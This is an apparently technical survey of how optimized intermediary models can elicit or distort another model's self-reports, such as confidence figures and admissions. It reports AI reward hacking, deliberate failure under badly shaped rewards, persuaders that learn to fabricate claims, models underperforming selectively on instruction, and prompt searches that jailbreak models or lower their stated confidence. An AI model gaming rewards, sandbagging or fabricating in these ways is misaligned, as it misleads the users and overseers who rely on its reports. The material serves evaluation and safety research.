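# When an optimized intermediary learns to manipulate another model's self-reports

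## Intermediaries, self-reports and how to tell elicitation from distortion

Developers can steer a language model without changing its weights by changing the text it receives. Increasingly, a second model writes that text. The writer, or *intermediary*, can be a model or a search procedure, and an optimization process adjusts it according to what the *target model* produces in response. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write case-by-case advice for commercial models whose weights were inaccessible. *RLPE* (2026) describes a similar policy that writes whole prompts after reading a fixed model's past attempts. In both, the reward depends on how well the target model does its task.

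The reward can also depend on the target model's *self-reports*, which are its statements about itself or its own answer. Someone might reasonably train an intermediary to draw out franker or better-judged self-reports. Training can raise the reward in two ways. In *elicitation*, the intermediary's new wording makes the report carry more accurate information about the target model. In *distortion*, the new wording changes the report without making it more accurate, or makes it less accurate. The reward alone may not distinguish the two.

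*Prompt4Trust* (Kriz, Janes and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical imaging example of its trained intermediary at work. The question $x$ shows a brain scan and asks which of four diseases the tissue loss suggests. Asked directly, the target model wrongly picks multiple sclerosis with 90% confidence. The intermediary then adds a text $z$ advising the target model to look for unusual patterns and weigh the diagnostic criteria for each option. The target model's answer $y$ is now Alzheimer's disease, which is correct, and its reported confidence $c$ is 80%. During training, a reward $r$ computed from some of these quantities makes the intermediary more likely to write the kind of text that received higher rewards.

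A target model's self-report can be a confidence percentage, a critique listing the faults in its own answer, or an admission of something it knows or has done. Confidence percentages are the easiest to score, because they can be compared with whether each answer was right. Scoring a critique requires a judge, and an admission can be scored only if the evaluator already knows what the model was hiding.

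### What goes into the reward

Suppose first that $r$ depends only on the report. Training then can't distinguish a true report from a false one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment using historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A sender model played the prosecutor and a receiver model played the juror. The sender's reward was the rise in the receiver's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. For one small sender, facing a receiver that started at 10%, a hundred training steps raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The sender also began using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which target the stated probability directly and offer no evidence. Honest tactics such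 as logical appeal were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest. The receiver was judging a court case rather than reporting on itself, so the experiment does not test self-reports directly.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took that step by rewarding a persuader for changes in a listener model's answers. After each turn, a copy of the listener was asked three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was more open to the proposal than before. Its answers were measured by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Because a persuader could keep improving the listener's answers indefinitely without ever asking for a decision, the researchers added a larger reward tied to whether the listener finally accepted. This stops the stalling but doesn't check whether the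 listener's account of its own openness is true.

A second kind of reward comes from a grader, usually another language model, that reads the report and scores it for candor or usefulness. The intermediary is then rewarded for eliciting whatever scores well. A contrite list of weaknesses may do so whether or not the answer has those weaknesses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that honesty can still be the best policy when evaluators err at random, but that a model may gain by being dishonest if it learns a pattern in their errors. The argument concerns training the reporting model itself, but an intermediary that learns the pattern in a grader's errors may gain in much the same way.

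Checking a model's report against the right answer rules out the crudest ways to manipulate it, but a less obvious one remains, which is to change the model's answer. If the reward is minus the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, a wrong answer at 0% confidence earns the maximum of zero, just as a right answer at 100% does. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on this reward and on a logarithmic version of it. Accuracy for their main test model fell to nearly zero on four datasets.

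A bonus for correctness helps only if it is large enough. One of the schemes that Tan and colleagues tested pays $1+\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. A model whose chance of being right is $p$, and which reports $p$ honestly, can expect

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for every $p$ between zero and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% earns zero. So on any question harder than that, failing on purpose pays better than trying. In one reading-comprehension dataset this scheme cut accuracy on easy questions from 63% to 20%, and on hard ones from 21% to 2%. Adding a full point for correctness to the squared-gap reward is safe by the same reasoning, since the expected payoff becomes $p^2$, which always rises with $p$. Tan and colleagues trained the answering model, but the incentive belongs to the reward and would act on an intermediary just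 as well.

The fourth option is to plant a secret in the target model and check the report against it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) does this with models trained to hide something, including a "Taboo" model that gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The researchers know the word, so they can mark an admission as true or false. But a reader can sometimes work out the word from the hints, and an intermediary that did so could coax the target model into repeating its guess. The match would then be little evidence of the target model's willingness to disclose. Also, if every target model in training has a secret, wording that makes any model confess will score perfectly, and only a control model with nothing to hide would reveal the problem.

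### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The standard measures of stated confidence disagree in ways that matter here. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. It is usually summarized by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually summarized by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so lower is better.

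Now take ten questions of which the target model gets seven right, and four ways it might report.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the seven right answers, 30% on the three wrong | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 100% on five easy questions (all right), 40% on five hard ones (two right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

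A model that gets seven of ten answers right is perfectly calibrated if it says "70%" every time. The user learns how good the model is overall, but not which three answers to throw out. *CALIBER* (2026) and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) both make this objection to judging confidence by calibration alone. The model in the third row is measurably worse calibrated but far more useful.

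The Brier score is harder to game. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that for a given set of answers, reporting the true probabilities gives the best score. Even so, an intermediary could produce the change from the first row to the second by attaching the same sentence, "report 70%", to every question. The Brier score would improve by 0.06 without the user learning anything about any single answer. Current models have plenty of room for such easy gains. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 frontier models and found that several did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing randomly among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

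The last row can mislead in the opposite direction. Its AUROC is high, yet the report depends only on how hard the question is. An intermediary that reads the question could estimate its difficulty and tell the target model what number to report. The user would get better information, but it would come from the intermediary, and the target model would only relay it.

### Four tests

Discrimination is therefore the natural first test, and it is best measured across repeated attempts at the same question. If the target model gets the question right only sometimes, its confidence should be higher on the correct attempts, and question difficulty cannot explain that gap.

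The next test is whether the gain carries over to new questions and to target models that weren't used in training. If it doesn't, the intermediary was probably exploiting one model's quirks. A gain that does carry over is still weaker evidence of elicitation than it seems, because manipulation can transfer too. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a persuader trained against a single Llama model also became more persuasive to models from two other families. The fabrications that Wei and colleagues observed likewise spread to house sales and nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

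In the third test, an experimenter changes $z$ itself by deleting it, paraphrasing it, or swapping in the text written for a different question. If a text about a brain scan lowers confidence just as much when attached to a chest X-ray, it is lowering confidence regardless of the question. Some movement under rewording is normal, so the test needs a baseline. *Look It Up* (2025) put two equivalent confidence requests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting figures. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence less stable when the wording of the confidence request changed (0.913 on its robustness score) than when the wording of the answer request did (0.986). An intermediary that rewrites the confidence request is therefore changing the wording that affects stated confidence more. Reading $z$ is also worthwhile. *Prompt Optimization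 Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studied an optimizer that rewrites prompts to raise a score, and found that prompts which reliably led to reward hacking (raising the score by means that fail the task's purpose) often described the trick in plain words.

Last, the self-report should agree with some measure that the intermediary had no reason to influence. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose judging a model's descriptions of itself by their consistency with its behavior. On this view, a model that claims 80% confidence should mostly give the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Readings of the model's internal activity can also serve as the measure for comparison. The agreement has to hold question by question, because two measures can have the same average even when their values on individual questions are unrelated.

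### An intermediary trained on stated confidence

One published experiment trains a policy directly on a second model's stated confidence, and it is the one behind the brain-scan example. Kriz and colleagues used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters as the intermediary and a 2-billion-parameter vision model, with its weights fixed, as the target. The questions were multiple-choice and came with medical images; the intermediary read the words and never received the image. For each of 5,000 training questions it wrote eight candidate texts, and training favored those that scored above their group's average. The reward was

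$$r = \begin{cases}\ln c & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-c) - 1 & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

with a very large penalty for a response that software could not parse.

After training, the ECE on 2,000 test questions fell from 0.517 to 0.163 and the Brier score from 0.523 to 0.264, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 46.0%. A fixed instruction to think step by step and avoid overconfidence barely improved calibration (ECE 0.493). *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) likewise found no hand-written prompting strategy that consistently improved calibration on such questions.

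It is harder to tell how much of the gain is elicitation. If the target model had given the same answers with 47% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.249, slightly better than the 0.264 it earned. Giving every answer the same lower confidence could therefore have produced the whole headline gain. Kriz and colleagues report no AUROC, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. After training, confidence averaged 57% on wrong answers and, given the published Brier score and ECE, between about 60% and 70% on right ones. Before training, it averaged 96% on wrong answers and at most about 97% on right ones. The gap thus grew from at most about one percentage point to somewhere between 3 and 12, a real but modest improvement. The improvement looks larger among the most confident answers. Of those given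 at 85% confidence or above, 77% were right, compared with 45% before training, but Kriz and colleagues do not report how many answers were in that group.

The trained intermediary also improved calibration in two larger target models it had not been trained with, cutting ECE from 0.387 to 0.289 in one and from 0.371 to 0.302 in the other. Accuracy fell by 3.5 and 3.2 points, which Kriz and colleagues describe as comparable. The drop deserves more scrutiny because their reward equals the faulty scheme from Tan and colleagues minus a constant, which has no effect when training only compares candidates within a group. On any question the target model would get right less than about 65% of the time, the intermediary maximizes its reward by eliciting a wrong answer at 0% confidence. Accuracy rose on the model used in training, so the intermediary did not fully learn this strategy, possibly because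 the parsing penalty blocks the easiest way to carry it out, having the target model decline to answer. The accuracy losses on the larger models could come from this incentive or from an ordinary mismatch between models.

The other two tests have not been done. Kriz and colleagues compared results with and without the intermediary's text, but did not paraphrase it or swap it between questions. Those checks would have helped, because the sample text never mentions confidence and it is unclear why advice on reading a scan should lower the model's stated confidence. They did sample the target model 21 times per question and derive a confidence score from how consistent its answers were, but they used this as a competing method and never checked whether the model's stated confidence tracked it. There seems to be no experiment even this direct for self-critiques and admissions, where the evidence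 comes from studies that each cover part of the question.

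## Models trained to advise or investigate another model

An intermediary can learn a surprising amount from a numerical score alone. The best evidence comes from experiments in which Asawa and colleagues trained small models, called *advisors*, to write advice for a target model. A program or a judge scored the target model's answer, and they used the score to train the advisor. They never asked the target model for a self-report.

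### How a score becomes advice

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works by comparison. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same question, say eight, and the target model answers once with each. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_8$, each piece of advice receives an *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes the wording of a piece of advice slightly more probable if its advantage is positive and slightly less probable if it is negative. For example, if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and three of the eight answers to a question are right, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The three successful pieces of advice then get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five get −0.77. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage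 is zero and the advisor learns nothing from that question.

Asawa and colleagues tried this on a tax benchmark. The target model receives a person's tax profile and the full filing instructions, and must work out the amount owed or refunded. GPT-4.1 mini alone got 64.8% right. With an untrained advisor it got 52.0%, so a second model's text did harm until the reward had shaped it. With the trained advisor it got 76.8%. GEPA, a prompt optimizer that writes one fixed prompt for every question, reached 58.4%. The trained advisor then raised the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6% with no further training. The test set had only 25 problems, so these gains amount to three problems for GPT-4.1 mini and between four and five for GPT-5.2. (The percentages must average several runs, since one pass over 25 problems can't produce 64.8%.)

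The tax experiment used a three-step variant in which the target model attempts an answer, the advisor comments on it, and the target model revises it. The advisor then only has to check an answer, and Asawa and colleagues found that it learned to do this better than it learned to advise without seeing one. The variant is less suitable for self-reports because the advisor can judge whether the first answer is right and pass that judgment on as advice about confidence. The target model's revised confidence could then be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, even across repeated attempts at the same question, without the target model having judged its own answers.

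Advice can also give the target model knowledge it lacks. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, a trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a measure of overlap with reference translations. A human expert scores 51.6. The same advisor raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to GPT-5 already having most of the knowledge. They also compared advice with retraining, using an open model whose weights they could change. Direct training raised that model's score from 31.2 to 42.4, and advice alone raised it to 39.0, about 70% of the gain.

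Their coding experiment is a good example of a reward that stops an intermediary from gaining on one measure by giving up another. The aim was to have a coding agent fix software problems in fewer steps. An untrained advisor told to favor efficiency cut the average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. The training reward was

$$r = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if the problem remains unsolved}\\ 0.5 + 0.5\cdot\dfrac{40-\text{steps}}{40} & \text{if the agent solves it,}\end{cases}$$

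so the slowest success pays more than the fastest failure. After training, the agent solved 61.2% again and averaged 14.4 steps. A full-point bonus for correctness does the same job in a confidence reward.

### Preferences learned from a number

The personalization tasks matter most here, because in them the advisor had to discover something that no prompt mentioned. Five named people each had a preferred length for reviews of books and films. The advisor saw the name and the title of the work. With $L$ for the length of the review and $L^*$ for the person's preference, the reward was

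$$r = \frac{1}{1 + |L - L^*|/L^*}.$$

One of the five people, Matei, liked ten-word reviews. Before training, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words for a review of *Frankenstein*, citing a made-up preference for detailed analysis. A 550-word review gets a reward of about 0.02. After training, the advisor recommended eight to ten words, and a nine-word review gets 0.91. The average reward across all five people reached 0.94. The advisor's instructions had included a hint to think about length. When Asawa and colleagues removed the hint, the average was only 0.75 after five passes through the training data but reached 0.94 after twenty, so the advisor could discover by trial and error that length mattered and what each person wanted.

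Similar training matched five people's preferred reading levels 99.6% of the time, according to a judge model. In a larger run with 100 people, Asawa and colleagues listed everyone's preferred length in the target model's prompt, which raised the reward from 0.62 to 0.63, while the trained advisor reached 0.85. The advice gives little sign of where it came from. The advice with the invented preference and the advice with the correct one both begin "Given Matei's preference for", and a reader who couldn't see the rewards would have no reason to trust one over the other.

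Suppose such an advisor's reward were the target model's stated confidence. In the earlier example of a question with eight pieces of advice, the three right answers might come with confidence of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the five wrong ones with 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 95%. The mean is 80%, so GRPO would reinforce only the three pieces of advice that scored above it, all of which led to wrong answers. If the reward instead favored a particular confidence figure, the advisor would probably learn to ask for that figure, much as it learned to ask for ten words.

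Rewarding confidence that matches the right answer would prevent this, but a subtler problem would remain. Just as the advisor learned a different length for each name, it could learn a different confidence for each topic. Suppose the target model gets 90% of arithmetic questions and 40% of tax questions right. Over an even mix of the two, advising it to state 90% on arithmetic and 40% on tax gives an expected Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.2275 if it always states 65%. The target model would only be relaying the advisor's figure, as it would with an intermediary that judges each question's difficulty.

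Testing the advisor on another model wouldn't expose the manipulation either. The review-length advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini, also worked on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, raising the average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. Asawa and colleagues take such results as evidence that the advice is useful and interpretable, which is fair for reviews. But advice to report 70% would also transfer, because any capable model can follow that instruction as easily as one to write ten words.

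The effect on confidence may be weaker. The target model's prompt told it to write a review following the advisor's guidance, which accounts for some of its compliance. A model asked for its own honest estimate might give an advisor's suggestion less weight. Nobody seems to have tested this by running Advisor Models with a self-report as the reward.

### Searching backward from the answer

Advisors learn what to write from rewards based on the target model's output. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead chose the output first and trained an *investigator* to find a prompt that would produce it. Their target was mostly Llama-3.1 8B, an open-weight model, which let them compute the probability $p(y\mid x)$ that prompt $x$ leads to a chosen text $y$.

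The researchers first trained the investigator as a reverse model, which predicts a prompt from a reply. They used ordinary prompts paired with the target model's replies, with a million pairs in one experiment. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject, but they seldom make the target model likely to give the exact reply.

In preference training, the investigator proposes several prompts for each chosen text, and the target model's own probabilities determine which prompt in a pair is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that learns from such pairs, then makes the better prompt more likely. This works, but the investigator tends to settle on one strategy, and with DPO it drifted toward asking the target to repeat the text. For example, the prompt "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" can get a model to write "over the lazy dog", but so can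 "The quick brown fox jumps", which the model can simply continue.

To recover variety, Li and colleagues repeated the preference training with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds already favored. The score for a prompt in round $i$ became

$$\ln p(y\mid x) - \lambda \ln p_{i-1}(x\mid y),$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the average of the investigators from previous rounds. They recognized this as a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an older optimization method that improves a solution by mixing in one new component at a time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, suppose a repetition prompt has $\ln p(y\mid x) = -0.1$ and the earlier investigators give it a log-probability of −10. It scores 4.9. An unfamiliar prompt that works less well, at −1, but has a log-probability of −40 under the earlier investigators scores 19. So the next round moves toward the unfamiliar prompt, and the final investigator draws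 on all the rounds. In the experiment on ordinary web text, its prompts were far more varied than those from DPO alone, and the best of them worked slightly better.

The most quoted result, an 85% hallucination rate, is the share of false answers for which the investigator found a prompt that got the target model to support them. It doesn't measure how often the target hallucinates in ordinary use. Li and colleagues took false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The investigator wrote 25 candidate prompts for each answer, and the attempt counted as a success if the best of them worked. Llama-3.1 8B served as both target and judge. The success rate was 85.2%, and 93% with 75 candidates drawn from three rounds. The reverse model had already reached 81.7% before any preference training, so most of the success came from having a model that could write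 plausible prompts and giving it many tries.

The prompts also differ in how clearly they reveal a misconception. One prompt, meant to elicit the belief that red capes anger bulls, asked about the visual and auditory cues that matadors use. The target model volunteered that the cape's color stimulates the bull's instinct to charge, which looks like a real misconception. Another prompt, meant to elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, described being bitten in the first person. The target model replied with an account of the transformation. It was arguably continuing a story, but the judge still counted the reply as support for a false belief.

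Li and colleagues also trained an investigator to write prompts that would get replies matching given descriptions. The descriptions were of replies the target model had given to ordinary prompts. The investigator's prompts scored slightly higher on average than the ordinary prompts that had produced the original replies. When investigators targeted statements and requests that developers train models to refuse, they succeeded almost every time against the model they had trained on, but the same prompts worked much less often on commercial models.

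### The propensity bound

Investigators are hard to train when the behavior they look for is rare. If a prompt produces it in 0.15% of replies, eight samples will contain no instance about 99 times in 100, and GRPO then has no successes to compare with failures. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, addressed this in 2025 with the *propensity bound* (PRBO). Schwettmann's talk on the lab's work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes it as a way to smooth a sparse reward by sampling from a separate proposal model.

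The bound rests on a short piece of probability. Let $S$ be the set of replies that show the behavior, and let $q$ be a proposal that writes only such replies. For any prompt $x$,

$$\ln p(S\mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\ln p(y\mid x) - \ln q(y\mid x)\right],$$

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Suppose the behavior takes two forms, which the target model writes with probability 0.10% and 0.05%. A proposal that always writes the more common form gives a lower bound of 0.10%. One that writes the two forms in the ratio two to one gives the true total, 0.15%. A proposal that writes some third form, which the target model would produce once in a billion replies, gives a bound of one in a billion. That bound is still correct, but it is useless. In training, as *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) sets out, the reward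 adds a judge's score for how well the reply shows the behavior, and it can rise before the target model has ever shown the behavior when sampled directly.

Transluce also required the prompts to be realistic. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page, the agents learned to write natural-language prompts that elicited specified behaviors from open-weight models including DeepSeek-V3. They found that some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. A real user might send such a message, which makes this finding different from one obtained with a "repeat after me" prompt.

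In *WeirdChat*, the lab's later catalog, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) applied the same standard on a larger scale with other search methods. They collected more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behavior from six open-weight models, each triggered by a single user message. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers then sampled many more replies to estimate how often each behavior occurs. Some appear in about 1% of replies and others consistently.

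The searches also found gaps in the grading. An early rubric for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. People reviewed the transcripts over several rounds, and a language model revised the rubrics until the judge's labels matched the reviewers' labels. The same problem would be harder to fix in a grader of self-criticism or candor, because reviewers would need to know whether the target model's admission was true.

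### What an obtained statement is worth

If a model encourages self-harm, the reply itself is harmful, and one instance proves that the model can produce it in response to that message, whatever the explanation. A self-report, by contrast, matters because it should indicate something about the model that a reader can't easily check. Skilled prompting can make the model produce the same words without them indicating this.

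Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have a certain concealed flaw. When asked plainly, 30% of the flawed models admit it, and 1% of the sound models falsely do so. An admission then raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 77%. Now suppose a trained intermediary gets the admission from 98% of the flawed models and 90% of the sound ones. It obtains nearly all the true admissions, but also so many false ones that an admission raises the probability only to 11%. An admission is useful evidence only if flawed models make it much more often than sound ones, and rewarding the intermediary for admissions pushes both rates toward 100%.

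The investigator results make the second case plausible. A prompter that can get a model to support most of a list of false claims can probably get it to describe itself falsely too. But nobody has measured the rate of false admissions, which this argument depends on. Li and colleagues didn't aim their investigators at claims about the target model itself, or compare a model that had a trait with a matched model that lacked it. Their near-perfect results also apply to Llama-3.1 8B, the small model they trained against. It is fair to say that a trained prompter can get "almost any statement" from that model, but extending the claim to stronger models is a guess.

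Jailbreak searches call for the same caution. A high success rate is good evidence that a persistent search can overcome a model's refusals. It is weak evidence of what the model does when nobody is searching, and weaker evidence of any belief or intention behind the words. A failed search can be more informative. If a search that usually succeeds can't get a particular statement after many attempts, the model is probably disinclined to make it, provided the search is good at eliciting statements of that kind.

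Limiting which prompts the investigator can use restores some of an admission's value as evidence. Requiring realistic prompts rules out "repeat after me" and similar prompts, which work equally well whether or not the statement is true. In the invented example, a good limit would bring the false-admission rate among sound models back down by more than it reduced true admissions. Realism alone doesn't guarantee this, since the vampire prompt was fluent English and an ordinary user can ask a leading question. Realism is also hard to achieve. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve Petri, an automated auditing tool, by training prompt generators on real users' messages.

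Frequency estimates also help, because they show how often a model says something, such as in 2% of replies to similar messages, and not only that it said it. Researchers can estimate a rare behavior's frequency by sampling from an altered model that shows it often, then weighting each sample by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. If half of the altered model's replies show the behavior, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those replies, the estimate is 0.005%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every form the behavior takes, but becomes very unstable when a form common in the original is rare in the altered model.

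Prompted behavior seems especially likely to differ from behavior that occurs naturally. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 50 million replies from a small model to each of 20 prompts, enough to see what rare behaviors such as profanity look like when they occur naturally. They then tested ways of making those behaviors common. Adding a well-chosen system prompt took little compute, but the instances it produced matched the natural ones poorly, and using more compute to search for a prompt barely helped. Fine-tuning on natural instances did better, but only after about a million runs of the model, and it needs those rare instances to begin with. If self-reports behave the same way, the wording of an admission drawn out by a prompt may be a poor guide to the admissions the model would make unprompted.

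Even a good estimate of how often a prompt works doesn't measure how often people write such prompts. Schwettmann makes this point about Transluce's own methods and suggests using real user data and simulated users to measure that frequency. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* makes a related point in its 2026 introduction, that a rate measured under instruction or pressure "means little apart from the condition that produced it". In its experiments, an explicit instruction was enough to make all seven models underperform selectively.

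One alternative is to vary the conditions systematically instead of searching for whichever works best. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how 12 features of the environment changed unsanctioned behavior in 23 models, and took explicit steps to avoid circular analysis. Using an optimized intermediary risks that circularity, because training selects the prompts that produce the report, and the report is then treated as the finding.

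Knowing exactly how often a model claims 60% confidence or admits a fault, though, does not establish whether these self-reports are correct. That requires an independent check on the model, which can be built into the intermediary's reward. *AuditBench* (2026) could supply such a check. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that an investigator must identify. An investigator rewarded for naming the right behavior gains nothing from a false confession, unless it has also learned which false confessions tend to go with which behaviors.

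## Searches for prompts that lower stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, ran several searches that scored candidate prompts only on the confidence figure the target model wrote beside its answer, and kept the prompts that lowered it. The score did not depend on whether the answer was right. A few months earlier, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, had also presented elicited confidence as a way to attack language models.

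### How the searches work

Let $x$ be the text under attack, $x'$ an altered version of it, and $c(x')$ the confidence that the target model states after reading $x'$ with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The objective is

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sim}(x, x') > 0.8,$$

where sim is a similarity score from a separate model that compares the meanings of the two texts. Obadinma and Zhu attacked three parts of the prompt: the question, the system prompt (which explains the task and how to state confidence), and a worked example containing a sample question, answer and confidence figure.

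Most of their searches alter existing words. Two begin by deleting each word in turn to see how much the confidence depends on it. Suppose a model answers "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" with 90% confidence, but states 60% without "scurvy" and 88% without "prevents". The search starts with "scurvy", trying synonyms or misspellings and keeping one only if confidence falls and the similarity score stays high enough. Two cruder searches skip the ranking. One adds random typos for up to 25 rounds, and the other goes through the text substituting, swapping or deleting words at random. All four stop as soon as the model's answer changes.

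The other family produces a reusable string that goes at the end of the system prompt and leaves the question unchanged. It uses a genetic algorithm borrowed from a jailbreak optimizer. The algorithm starts with 20 strings, each with 20 random words from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. It scores each string by the target model's average confidence on small random samples of questions. It keeps the four strings that produce the lowest confidence and makes new ones by splicing pairs together and replacing a fifth of the words at random. After 20 to 50 generations, Obadinma and Zhu tested the best string on questions not used in the search. By their formula, one search takes roughly 36,000 to 65,000 calls to the target model. In a variant, GPT-4 writes the starting strings as ordinary sentences that indirectly encourage low confidence, then merges and rewords the better ones.

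The main targets were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Each test used 200 questions from one of three sets: medical entrance exams, TruthfulQA, or StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions need several steps of reasoning. The models gave their confidence in one of four ways: immediately with the answer, after step-by-step reasoning, separately for each step, or as an average over three attempts.

### Altered questions

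Random word edits to the question lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points across all questions. Ranked synonym substitution lowered confidence on 29.3% of questions, and by an average of 5.8 points overall. Random edits lowered confidence more when applied to the system prompt (11.2 points) or the worked example (9.0 points), although Obadinma and Zhu ran those tests with only two of the four ways of asking for confidence. Random edits to the question also lowered confidence in larger models, by 6.6 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 points for Llama-3-70B.

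One objection is that a model should be less sure of its answer when the question is garbled. Typos still cause errors in much newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that simulated keyboard slips cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88% to 77% on one set of yes-or-no questions and from 95% to 79% on a test of physical common sense. Compared with losses this large, a fall of six or seven points in confidence could be accurate, or even too small.

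Some of Obadinma and Zhu's own results also suggest that overconfidence is the bigger problem. They gave GPT-3.5 movie reviews that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes, without regard to confidence. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%, while stated confidence fell by only two to five points. In another test, they removed words from questions in order of importance. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value.

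The attacks had mixed effects on calibration, which should have worsened consistently if they were mainly distorting the reports. Obadinma and Zhu made 24 comparisons for each of the two larger models, and calibration error rose in 16 of GPT-4o's but fell in 14 of Llama-3-70B's. They suggest that Llama was overconfident to begin with, so lowering its confidence could make it look better calibrated.

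Trying many wordings of one question and keeping the lowest figure also creates a selection effect, so a search will find a fall even if no wording reliably lowers confidence. Suppose that harmless rewording moves a model's stated confidence up and down at random, with a standard deviation of three points. The lowest of 25 wordings would then be about six points below the average, which is close to the falls found by the question searches. The reusable strings mostly avoid this problem because they are tested on new questions.

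Random edits to the question also changed 42% of the answers that had been right and 74% of those that had been wrong, which makes the fall in confidence harder to interpret. If a model first gives answer A at 90% and then answer C at 70%, it may be reporting its confidence honestly both times, since the answers are different. Obadinma and Zhu checked this by repeating the random-edit search without allowing edits that changed the answer. Stated confidence fell by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 7.6 when those edits were allowed. Changed answers therefore don't explain the fall, but the questions in this check were still garbled.

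### Strings that leave the question alone

Putting the string in the system prompt avoids the objection that the question was garbled. The table gives averages over the three question sets and the four ways of asking. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu also added randomly chosen words related to uncertainty.

| Text added to the system prompt | Target model | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions with changed confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
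|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 58% | 45% | 62% |
| Evolved words | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 66% | 56% | 62% |
| Evolved sentences | Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 43% | 7% | 22% |
| Random words | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 39% | 6% | 21% |
| Evolved words | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 42% | 7% | 26% |
| Evolved sentences | GPT-3.5 | 6.7 | 69% | 7% | 26% |

The paper's headline figure, a cut in average confidence of up to 30%, matches the largest effect of any string: 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA. That result is suspect. The published percentages of changed answers imply that Llama got only about 11 of the 200 questions right before the attack, when guessing among four options would get about 50. Something had probably gone wrong in producing the answers or in reading them. (A similar claim, that the attacks changed up to 100% of right answers, rests partly on the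 same setup, where 100% appears to mean seven answers out of seven.)

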